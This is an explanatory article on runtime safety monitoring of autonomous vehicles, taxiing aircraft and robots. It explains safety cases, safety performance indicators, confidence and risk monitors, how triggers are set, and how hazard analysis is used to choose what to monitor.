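# Safety performance indicators, confidence monitors and risk monitors for autonomous systems: what each measures and how triggers are set

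## What runtime safety monitoring is for, and the terms it uses

Runtime safety monitoring checks whether the grounds for approving an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot still hold while it is in service. Those grounds are usually set out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. New British defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. For road vehicles, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules combine a safety case with continuous monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's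 delegate told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The regulation is not yet binding, because countries have six months to block it under a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

### Why approval before deployment is not enough

A safety case written before deployment rests on predictions. Some are wrong from the start, though engineers discover this only in operation, and others become false later because the surroundings change or a component performs worse than it did in testing. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, expect autonomous systems to face more such changes than conventional ones, partly because developers keep updating their learned models. Learned components also make the predictions harder to check. A neural network's behaviour comes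 from its training examples, and Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, note that training and test data are always finite and the operating context is never fully understood.

A system that has been mathematically proven safe can still fail if the proof's assumptions stop holding during operation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, verified a model of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor. The proof assumed that the vehicle's sonar readings and its response to steering commands would stay within fixed error bounds. Murky water can break the first assumption and a strong current can break the second, and the vehicle may then hit an obstacle despite the proof. However, a broken assumption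 does not always lead to an accident. If the vehicle has already detected an obstacle, for instance, the assumption that it never overlooks one does not matter at that moment.

Robotaxis provide recent examples from ordinary service. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and several had driven into closed areas, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A repair also relies on a prediction that it will work. In November 2025 Waymo had issued a software fix for robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. A year later the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked and stated that most of the reported incidents came after the fix was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

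### An aircraft that taxis itself

The standard small example in this field is an aircraft that follows the runway centreline without a pilot. A camera on the wing films the runway ahead. From each image a neural network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into steering commands. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, worked on an aircraft of this design with a largest acceptable offset of 2 m on either side. A simplified safety case for it could have these parts:

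| Part | For the taxiing aircraft | How service could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The aircraft does not run off the side of the runway | It runs off |
| Sub-claim | It stays within 2 m of the centreline | It strays further, with or without harm |
| Evidence | Simulated runs in which the offset stayed below 2 m | The installed software differs from the software in the tests |
| Assumption | The camera has a clear view of the centreline | Another runway crosses and interrupts the marking |
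| Assumption | Light and weather resemble those in the tests | The aircraft taxis at dawn |

A *claim* is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold, and a sub-claim is a claim that supports another. The sub-claim here leaves some margin, since an aircraft 3 m off the line is usually still on the runway. The two assumptions describe part of the *operating domain*, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and traffic that the approval covers.

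Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found examples of the threats in the right-hand column in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They ran Boeing's experimental version, TaxiNet, through more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions. Their limit was stricter, at 1.5 m: the aircraft had to come within it in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Causes of failure included dim early-morning light, the aircraft's own shadow moving across the picture on clear afternoons, and a crossing runway that hid the markings about 1,450 m along. When the team gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failing run succeeded, which showed that the network's errors had caused the failures. These percentages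 do not estimate reliability in service, because many runs began several metres off the line and at an angle. They do show that a network can depend on a narrow set of conditions that nobody has written down.

Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 or 83%, depending on how the team sampled the images, and removed the dependence on time of day. The network still failed at the crossing runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a taxiing network with a similar sensitivity. From the same starting point, it completed its task in the morning but left the runway at night.

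Engineers often draw the route from such a cause to an accident as a *bow-tie diagram*, with *threats* on the left, a *hazard* in the middle, *consequences* on the right, and *barriers*, or safeguards, on both sides of the hazard. In the diagram in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), the threats are markings that the camera cannot detect and a controller that steers away from the line. The hazard is an offset beyond the allowed limit, and the consequence is an excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Switching away from the learned perception is one of the barriers before the hazard, and emergency braking is a barrier after it. Runtime monitoring is also a barrier in this diagram, so a safety case has to allow for the possibility that it fails. The system and its barriers together have to meet a *target level of safety*,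 the highest accepted probability of the harmful event per unit of use. The paper's illustrative target is one excursion per million taxi operations.

### From static to dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) introduced the proposal to tie monitoring to the safety case itself. Operators already tracked hazards and measured safety performance, but the paper proposed connecting those measurements to changes in the safety argument, so that a bad result would show which claim it undermined. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney complained of the perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it".

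*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that a safety argument should be left alone once a system is in operation. On this view, if operation forces a change, the argument was invalid from the start, and frequent revision should worry a regulator. The paper proposes a modest alternative, in which operation is used to confirm that the approved level of safety persists. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists many names now used for this idea, including runtime certification and through-life assurance. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) found that practical applications were still scarce.

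### Three kinds of monitoring

A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim to check whether that claim has failed in service. Engineers measure it over a stated *exposure*, which can be a distance, a time or a number of operations. For the taxiing aircraft, the SPI could be the number of times the offset passed 2 m in 1,000 taxi operations. A count over the threshold is evidence against the claim.

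A *confidence monitor* estimates how likely it is that a required property holds now, or will hold in the next few moments. Engineers call the property an *assurance property* when it is precise enough to have a probability, such as "the true offset is below 2 m". A probability is needed because the true offset may be unavailable during taxiing, leaving the aircraft with only the network's estimate, which is itself in doubt. An ordinary runtime monitor compares measured values with a limit and returns a yes or a no, which *CUBICS* (2026) describes as still the typical output. Asaadi and colleagues' measure draws on several sources, including ordinary monitors, and also gives a forecast.

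A *risk monitor* estimates how dangerous the present situation is, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. An aircraft 2.5 m off the line violates the same property whether it is moving at walking pace on a wide, dry runway or at 25 knots on a wet one, but the second case is much more dangerous. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* argues for estimating risk during operation and using the estimate to select a countermeasure. *Dynamic risk assessment* means estimating risk from current data, instead of once at design time from worst-case assumptions.

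Labels in the literature overlap. Denney, Menzies and Pai classify a forecast of the aircraft's offset as "runtime risk assessment", but its main output is the probability of exceeding the limit, which is a confidence estimate in the sense above. The number a monitor outputs is therefore a safer guide to its type than its label.

### Seconds and months

Monitoring runs on two timescales, which Denney and colleagues call the inner loop, during a mission, and the outer loop, between missions. In the inner loop, there can be very little time to respond. Asaadi and colleagues had their monitor look ahead two seconds, in six steps of a third of a second each. They based this on how long the aircraft takes to leave the runway once it has passed the 2 m limit. Two seconds is too short for people to hold a review, so the response has to be automatic.

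The outer loop covers weeks or months and often a whole fleet. An event with a target rate of one in a million operations will almost never occur in any single mission, so only pooled records can show whether its rate is rising. Pooled records are also needed to detect *practical drift*, a gradual, unnoticed loss of safety margin as operating practice departs from approved practice. People make the decisions in the outer loop, and Asaadi and colleagues argue that the written argument should be revised there because it is meant to convince people.

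Confidence and risk monitors belong mostly to the inner loop and SPIs to the outer, but this division isn't strict. For example, Herd and Heinemann compute an SPI on every camera frame from the share of traffic cones that a detector misses, and use it to update confidence in the safety case as the vehicle drives.

### Monitor, criterion, trigger, corrective action

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy distinguish four parts of runtime monitoring, although "monitor" often refers loosely to everything from the sensor to the emergency stop. The *monitor* collects the information, the *criterion* is the quantity engineers use to judge it, the *trigger* is the condition on that quantity that prompts a response, and the *corrective action* is that response. The first example below is theirs, from a fleet of self-driving cars, and the second comes from Asaadi and colleagues' aircraft.

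| | Fleet of cars | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Record of missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Running estimate of the true offset |
| Criterion | Misses per 1,000 miles | Probability that the offset is 2 m or more |
| Trigger | Rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10% | Probability reaches 30% |
| Corrective action | Assess the impact, then rebut the finding or restrict use | Slow down or stop |

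Any one of these parts can be wrong even if the others are right. The fleet's records may leave out many of the misses. A rate per 1,000 miles can hide that nearly all misses happen at night. A 10% margin may be too loose or too tight, and a speed restriction may do nothing about the cause. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore include a badly chosen trigger among the things to look for after a trigger fires. They also use "monitor" broadly enough to include paperwork, such as a maintenance record showing that a camera has gone more than six months without calibration.

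### Four tools from probability

A *binomial count* gives the chance of seeing a certain number of failures in a fixed number of tries. If each of *n* tries fails with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *x* failures is C(*n*, *x*) · *p*^*x* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*), where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* tries fail. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, the chance over ten uses is about 35% for no failures, 39% for one, 19% for two and 7% for three or more. Three failures in ten uses would therefore be reason to suspect, but not proof, that the safeguard has got worse. The formula requires the tries to be independent and *p* to stay the same, and ten taxi operations in one foggy morning may not meet either condition.

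The *Beta distribution* handles the reverse problem, in which the counts are known and *p* is not. It describes how plausible each possible success rate is, and its two parameters work like tallies of successes and failures. Denney and Pai imagine 32 flight tests of the barrier that switches off the learned perception, with 24 successes and 8 failures, and summarise them as Beta(24, 8). The mean is 24/32, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.075. Three successes and one failure, Beta(3, 1), give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.19, because four tests provide much less evidence than 32. Each new result adds one to a tally, so another success turns Beta(24, 8) into Beta(25, 8), with a mean of 0.76. The raw tallies cannot be used when there are no failures, because both parameters must be above zero. Herd and Heinemann avoid this by starting with one notional success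 and one notional failure.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from influences to effects, together with the probabilities of each effect given its influences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one camera image in ten is unlike the training images. The chance that the aircraft is more than 2 m off the line is 2% with a normal image and 30% with an unusual one. If we don't know which kind of image it is, the chance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8%. If a detector correctly flags the image as unusual, the chance rises to 30%. The network can also be used to infer an influence from its effect. If the aircraft turns out to be off the line, the chance that the image was unusual is 0.03/0.048, or about 63%. Asaadi and colleagues' confidence monitor is a larger network of this kind, which repeats at each time step.

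A *false alarm* is a trigger firing when nothing is wrong, and a *miss* is a trigger failing to fire when something is. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 moments of taxiing, the aircraft is beyond the 2 m limit. A monitor that fires in 18 of those 20 has a miss rate of 10%. If it also fires in 49 of the other 980 moments, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are genuine, because safe moments are so much more common than unsafe ones. Asaadi and colleagues count "the property holds" as the positive result, so in their tables the miss rate is one minus the specificity, where many readers would expect one minus the sensitivity. Both rates also depend on *ground truth*, a record of where the aircraft really was. A simulator provides this automatically, but on a real runway someone has to measure it independently of the camera and network under test.

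## Deciding what to monitor and with which kind of monitor

Engineers often choose what to monitor by judgement alone, or use whatever data the vehicle already records. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy object that neither approach lets anyone justify the choice. They instead derive the monitors from the safety case, by working out before deployment how events in service could prove each part of it wrong. Other engineers start from a hazard analysis, or from the kinds of uncertainty the system faces. Once a team has decided what to monitor, it has to decide how to monitor each item, and sometimes a check of the paperwork is enough.

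### Challenging the safety argument

A conventional safety case gives only reasons to believe its claims, and a *dialectic argument* adds reasons to doubt them. Each doubt is stated as a *challenge*, a statement that would undermine part of the safety case if true. *Counter-evidence* is whatever would show that the challenge is true. Much of the literature calls anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim in this way a *defeater*. Before deployment the challenges are hypothetical, but once they are written down, the operator knows what to look for later.

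Applied to the taxiing aircraft, the method of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy could go as follows:

1. Take one element of the safety argument, which can be a claim, an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Suppose it is the assumption that light and weather resemble those in the tests.
2. State a challenge that could become true in service. The aircraft might taxi at dawn, in dimmer light than any test included.
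3. Name the counter-evidence, such as a record of a taxi operation in that light.
4. Choose a monitor to collect the counter-evidence and a criterion for judging it. The monitor could be a light meter beside the camera, and the criterion the brightness of the scene.
5. Set the trigger, for instance any reading below the dimmest test.

The team repeats these steps for every element of the argument. Each monitor then traces back to a claim, so a reviewer can see why each monitor is there and what would reveal that a claim has failed.

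The paper's own example is part of a safety case for a self-driving car. It argues that the component that detects objects meets a safety requirement, partly because it passed its tests and partly because the developers designed and built it soundly. The example has nine items of counter-evidence, including these five:

| Claim | Challenge | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test rate by 10% |
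| The tests cover the operating domain | The operating context differs from the prediction | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images fall outside the range in the tests |
| The test vehicle represents those in service | Someone has changed the vehicle | Changes to sensors, processors and similar parts | Whether the change may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
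| The design has no errors that could contribute to hazards | Problems have come to light in service | Software bug reports | Errors in object detection | Notice of such an error |
| The development was sound | The software has changed since deployment | Software version | Change to the detection software | An unapproved version is running |

The 10% margin is based on the detector's test results. Its miss rate was well below the required limit, so the rate can rise by a tenth and still meet the requirement. For example, if the requirement allows two misses per 1,000 miles and testing found one, the trigger fires when the rate exceeds 1.1. This warns that the test results no longer describe the vehicles in service.

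The other four items are reports of hazardous incidents, overdue camera calibration, camera drift faster than the design assumed, and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) that stops delivering data. Five of the nine triggers are events, such as a notice or an unapproved version, that need no calculated threshold.

The method can require information that nobody can collect directly. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a car approaching a crosswalk. Safety engineers might want to monitor the probability of a missed pedestrian, but nothing on the car measures this, because the car cannot count the pedestrians it fails to notice. The specialists who built the detector can offer substitutes, such as an uncertainty estimate from several networks run together,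 or the weather, time of day and speed, which all affect detection. An operator can still count misses afterwards by having people review recordings, but that takes far longer.

The trigger for the operating context has a different weakness. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that an input's resemblance to the training data does not determine whether it is safe. The same applies to a comparison with test images. The trigger may fire on a harmless but unfamiliar input and fail to fire when the detector misses a pedestrian in ordinary daylight, so it cannot replace the count of misses.

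A more basic limit is that the method starts from what the safety case contains. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists three sources of gaps in a safety case: weak evidence, an incomplete breakdown of claims into sub-claims, and assumptions that fail in service. An analyst who goes through the argument will reach the evidence and the written assumptions, but not a missing sub-claim. The analyst can challenge the reasoning used to split up the parent claim, but has to think of the missing part unaided.

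*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that finding defeaters is laborious and depends on analysts' judgement and creativity, which leaves room for confirmation bias. It also cites the view that a systematic search can counteract this bias. This is a reason to go through the argument element by element rather than brainstorm.

Claims low in the argument are often the most useful to monitor. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, they fail more often than high-level claims and with less severe results, because other safeguards and margins stop the failure from spreading. Monitoring them therefore provides data sooner, usually before anyone is hurt. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, also recommend attaching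 SPIs to detailed sub-claims. They represent the uncertainty in the safety case numerically, then look for defeaters and turn them into SPIs. They demonstrated this method on a driving function for construction zones.

### Working back from hazards

Hazard analysis starts from the accidents that must not happen and works back to their causes. One form, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), identifies *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Braking at a given moment may prevent a collision on a dry road but come too late on a snowy one. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used STPA to design monitors for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking.

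In one of their scenarios, the car accelerates while the emergency brake is on. Normally the braking controller sends a status signal to the speed controller, which then releases the throttle. The team identified three ways in which this could fail and wrote a condition to check for each:

| Cause | Condition to check | Place of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller does not respond to the signal | When the signal indicates braking, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
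| The signal arrives late | The gap between successive messages stays below a set time | Communication network |
| The braking controller brakes without updating the signal | When deceleration exceeds a set value, the signal indicates braking | Braking controller |

The team then simulated the missing update. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and at four seconds the gap to the object ahead was down to 1.9 m, against a safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor on the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The other two did not fire, because the speed controller was responding correctly to the signal it received and the messages were arriving on time. In a second simulation, an attacker sent extra messages over the network and delayed the distance readings. The network monitor fired first, and the monitor on the braking controller later.

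These results show that whether a monitor detects a fault at all can depend on where it is placed. The team injected only faults it had already identified, so the results do not show how complete the analysis was.

Learned perception makes it harder to turn a hazard into a condition that a monitor can check. To keep a mobile factory robot from hitting a person, a monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for a car. A laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. Raw camera pixels don't identify people either.

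Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers should monitor the learned component itself. They suggest using the hazard analysis to work out when its errors matter, which they say nobody had yet tried for this kind of monitor. In one study they review, an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

An analysis of control actions can easily overlook outdated evidence. Every command may still look correct when a camera is overdue for calibration or a test vehicle no longer matches the fleet. Hazard analysis can also examine the assumptions behind engineering and management decisions. In *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*, Leveson looks in those assumptions for *leading indicators*, which give warning before harm occurs. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard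 guide to STPA, also has a chapter on leading indicators.

### Sorting monitors by uncertainty

Both approaches rely on people to foresee what could go wrong. Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) argue in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* that designers struggle to list every uncertainty. They distinguish *known unknowns* from *unknown unknowns*. For the taxiing aircraft, glare from a low sun is a known unknown if the designers expect it but cannot predict when it will occur or how badly it will affect the network. A crossing runway that hides the markings is an unknown unknown if nobody has thought of it.

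*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch, 2023) divides uncertainty into three types. *Aleatory* uncertainty is the chance variation that a probability model describes, such as the scatter in the network's estimates in familiar light. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the model's parameters, such as not knowing the error rate in fog precisely after only five tests there. *Ontological* uncertainty means that the model is incomplete, as when it has no entry for crossing runways. More tests in fog would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but would not add crossing runways to the model.

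According to Herd and Heinemann's summary, Schleiß and colleagues' framework has three classes of monitor. The first covers what the designers already know about, including known unknowns, and the second covers unknown unknowns. The third is labelled ACP, which in safety arguments usually stands for *assurance claim point*, a place where the argument needs a separate justification for confidence. The second and third classes both address *assurance uncertainty*, which *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains as uncertainty about how much confidence to have that a claim holds or will hold. Herd and Heinemann place their own SPIs under assurance uncertainty.

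A monitor for unknown unknowns has to detect general signs that something is wrong, because it cannot test for a particular cause. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes MarMot, a method that uses *metamorphic relations* to detect unforeseen situations that could make a car leave the road. A metamorphic relation states how an output should change when the input changes in a certain way. For example, a mirrored image of a straight road should produce a mirrored steering command. If it does not, something may be wrong, even if the cause is unknown. Schleiß and colleagues want the detection of an unknown hazardous condition to prompt both an immediate safety reaction and a redesign.

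Sorting monitors by uncertainty works better as a check on an existing list than as a way to create one, because it does not tell a team which quantity to measure or which claim is concerned. If every monitor on the list is designed to detect an already identified failure, the list does not cover unknown unknowns.

### Which approach finds more

None of these works applies two of the approaches to the same system and counts what each finds. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give a simplified illustration and leave case studies by independent engineers to future work. Gautham and colleagues tested two scenarios.

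Schubert and colleagues come closest to a comparison, based on their work on prototype vehicles in a German research project with about 40 institutions. Safety engineers there worked down from safety requirements, while specialists in each function worked up from the ways it could fail. For a camera, the specialists' approach identifies problems such as glare, dirt or a plastic bag on the lens, overheating, and a dead processor. Because a dead processor cannot report its own failure, separate hardware has to detect that its regular "heartbeat" signal has stopped. Schubert and colleagues report that each group found its own direction easier and that the two may produce different indicators. They recommend merging the results in a single log but give no figures for the overlap.

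The case for combining approaches therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement. No claim in the simplified safety case for the taxiing aircraft mentions timing, so challenging its parts one by one would probably not reveal that a delayed camera image could produce a late steering command. An analyst using STPA would look for that kind of fault. But an analysis of steering commands would probably not reveal that the installed software differs from the tested software. A sensible order is to challenge the safety case first, then use hazard analysis to look for missing claims and add any to the argument, so that each resulting monitor refers to a claim.

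### The three kinds of monitor side by side

Once a team has its list of challenges, it can compare what each kind of monitor offers:

| | Safety performance indicator | Confidence monitor | Risk monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | How often something happens that counts against a claim | Probability that an assurance property holds now or in the next moments | Likelihood and severity of harm in the present situation |
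| Unit | Events per mile, hour or operation | Probability from 0 to 1 | Expected harm per hour, or a risk score |
| Timescale | Usually weeks or months | Fractions of a second to seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Data needed | Pooled records and the exposure behind them | Live sensor and network outputs, and a model built from earlier runs | Live data on the vehicle and its surroundings, and a model of hazards and barriers |
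| Ground truth needed? | Often, to find errors the vehicle did not notice; it can come later | To build and check the monitor, but not while it runs | To check the inputs and barrier failure rates; accidents are usually too rare to check the final estimate |
| Who or what acts | Safety staff, who may restrict or ground the fleet | The vehicle, automatically | The vehicle, or a person supervising it |
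| Typical blind spot | Bad conditions hidden in an average; very rare events | Conditions unlike those in the data behind the model | Hazards missing from the model |

Estimating an SPI separately for each situation, as *CUBICS* does, keeps bad conditions from disappearing in an overall average. Two levels each of rain, wind and daylight give eight situations. Each has only part of the data, so its estimate stays uncertain for longer.

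A confidence monitor can assess its property accurately and still fail to detect a hazard. For example, it may correctly report that the aircraft is almost certainly within 2 m of the centreline while another aircraft blocks the way ahead. A risk monitor can take the other aircraft into account, but only if its designers included collisions among the hazards.

### Matching a challenge to a monitor

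Some challenges concern facts that somebody already knows. If a car manufacturer starts buying cameras from a new supplier, this challenges the claim that the test vehicle represents the vehicles in service. The change appears in the purchasing records, so there is nothing to estimate. A procedural check that keeps cars with the new camera out of service until an engineer has decided whether the old test results still apply is enough. This is also faster than an SPI, which could reveal a problem only after the new cameras had missed enough pedestrians. The check fails if the supplier changes a part without telling anyone, but measuring camera drift or the fleet's miss rate may still reveal the change.

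Herd and Heinemann's use of the term SPI would include such checks. They distinguish SPIs that update continuously, those that update after an event such as a major software release, and those that people reassess only occasionally, such as a judgement of whether the data are representative. A designer who uses the term this broadly should still record which SPIs depend on a person remembering to send a notice.

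If a lidar stops delivering data, the car must respond within moments. An ordinary yes-or-no monitor can detect the missing signal and switch the car to a safe mode without estimating a probability.

A slow rise in missed pedestrians calls for an SPI because it can be detected only in records pooled across the fleet. Safety staff then need time to find the cause, which could be a new software version, a new district or an error in how they count misses.

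A confidence monitor suits a challenge that can become true within seconds and that the vehicle cannot check directly. For example, patches of fog over the runway may make the network's estimate of the aircraft's position unreliable. A running estimate of confidence lets the aircraft slow down before it strays, whereas a monthly count would come too late.

A risk monitor is more useful when the same fault is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. If a detector loses track of an object for half a second, the lapse matters little when the object is 100 m away and the car is at walking pace, but it could be fatal at 10 m and city speed. A confidence monitor with a single fixed limit would respond the same way in both cases, so it would either stop the car needlessly in the first or react too late in the second.

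One challenge can require two monitors. For example, the operating context may differ from the prediction because there is fog in front of the aircraft now, or because foggy operations gradually increase after an airline adds early flights. The immediate fog requires a confidence monitor and an automatic response, while the gradual increase requires an SPI, such as the share of taxi operations in fog each month, and someone to decide whether the approval still covers the operations.

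## Building a safety performance indicator

Developers of driverless vehicles take the term *safety performance indicator* from UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current edition, the third, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's store still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026.

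Under UL 4600, an SPI is a measured value that developers compare with a limit to test whether a particular claim in the safety case holds. The standard requires developers to have SPIs but sets no target values for them. Underwriters Laboratories states that it also sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so each developer has to choose and justify its own thresholds.

### What makes a measurement an SPI

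Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, explained the definition part by part with Aaron Kane. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, list four requirements:

- **A metric.** This is a value such as incidents per million kilometres. It can also describe how people design or look after the vehicle, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code.
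- **Evidence.** The value has to come from measurement. A failure rate that an engineer calculated from theory does not qualify.
- **A threshold.** If one camera misses 1% of objects, nobody can tell whether that is good enough without knowing what the other sensors detect. The comparison can be complicated, but it has to end in true or false.
- **A claim.** The result has to bear on a particular statement in the safety case.

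A measurement that lacks a threshold or a claim is an ordinary *key performance indicator* (KPI). Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, and jerky cornering might correlate with crashes, since sloppy control can cause both. But smoothness remains a KPI as long as no claim in the safety case depends on it. A developer could turn it into an SPI, using the same sensor data, by adding a claim that the steering controller does not oscillate and a limit on sideways jerk above which that claim is false.

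When the comparison is false, the SPI is *violated*, and under the definition the claim is false too, even if nobody was hurt. Suppose a safety case claims that the front camera misses at most 1% of pedestrians, but fleet recordings show that it misses 3%. The claim is false even if the lidar detected every pedestrian the camera missed and no car came near anyone. The safety case relies on a safeguard that is weaker than claimed, and if the lidar fails on a later trip, the car will depend on that camera alone. Koopman and Kane describe a violation as a sign that the safety argument needs repair.

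An individual vehicle does not always need to respond to a violation. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single car's incident may be within that rate.

A true SPI is weaker evidence about its claim than a false one. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* points out that a claim can be false while its SPI is true, because the SPI does not detect every way the claim can fail. For example, a camera's miss rate may stay below 1% overall while the camera misses most people in wheelchairs. Sources differ on whether a good result supports the claim. Koopman and Kane write that a true SPI does. Herd and Heinemann argue that in a safety argument without numbers, an SPI can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged, so a year of good results is taken into account only when experts review the argument. An argument that gives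 each claim a numerical degree of confidence can take account of good results directly.

Aviation used the term SPI before the car industry did. Aviation operators run *safety management systems*, in which they track hazards and measure safety performance, and their SPIs are operational measures. Koopman and Kane call the UL 4600 definition a superset of the aviation one because it also covers technical measures and measures taken during design. It is stricter in one respect, because it requires an SPI to relate to a safety case, whereas an airline can track runway excursions per 100,000 flights without having one.

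### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging indicator* counts harm that has happened, and a *leading indicator* counts something that may come before harm. The lagging examples below include a collision rate from *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the British transport ministry. They also include two crash outcomes that Waymo's researchers use in *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). The leading examples are adapted from *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021). The claims are illustrations.

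| Kind | Indicator | Claim it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Collisions with other vehicles per million miles | The car collides no more often than a careful human driver |
| Lagging | Crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles | Violent crashes stay below the accepted rate |
| Lagging | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles | The car seriously injures fewer people than human drivers do |
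| Leading | Entries into the buffer zone around a pedestrian per 1,000 miles | The car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians |
| Leading | Share of pedestrians that one sensor misses | The sensor meets its detection requirement |
| Leading | Defects found per 100 maintenance inspections | Maintenance keeps the cars in the condition in which they passed their tests |

Perren and colleagues distinguish an indicator from a single observation, such as one collision. To build an indicator, analysts collect observations over time, remove false positives, separate the rest by conditions that affect risk, and divide by exposure. Perren and colleagues call the result an SPI even before anyone has set a threshold, a looser usage than that in UL 4600.

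Lagging indicators measure the events people care about, but those events are rare. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A fleet that just met Koopman and Kane's budget of one incident per 100 million km would average about four incidents over that distance. A company with a hundredth of the mileage would most likely have none, even if its incident rate were several times the budget.

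Leading indicators provide far more data than lagging ones, but someone has to show that they are linked to harm. Perren and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established this link for automated vehicles, and that nobody could until the vehicles were in service. UL 4600 nevertheless rules out relying on lagging indicators alone, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

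The problem is more serious for some claims than for others. A sensor's miss rate is direct evidence about whether the sensor meets its requirement, so a developer can show that this claim is false without studying crashes. The missing link between miss rate and crashes matters when a developer uses the same miss rate to argue that collisions are becoming more or less likely.

### Whether leading indicators predict crashes

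The largest recent test concerns hard braking by human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The braking data came from cars connected to Google's Android Auto in September 2025, and the roughly 1.7 million crashes came from the previous ten years. Hard braking meant deceleration above 3 m/s², the threshold specified in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026). The team divided the number of events by the distance driven and fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts that vary more than chance would produce. The model controlled for traffic volume, segment length, road type, ramps and lanes.

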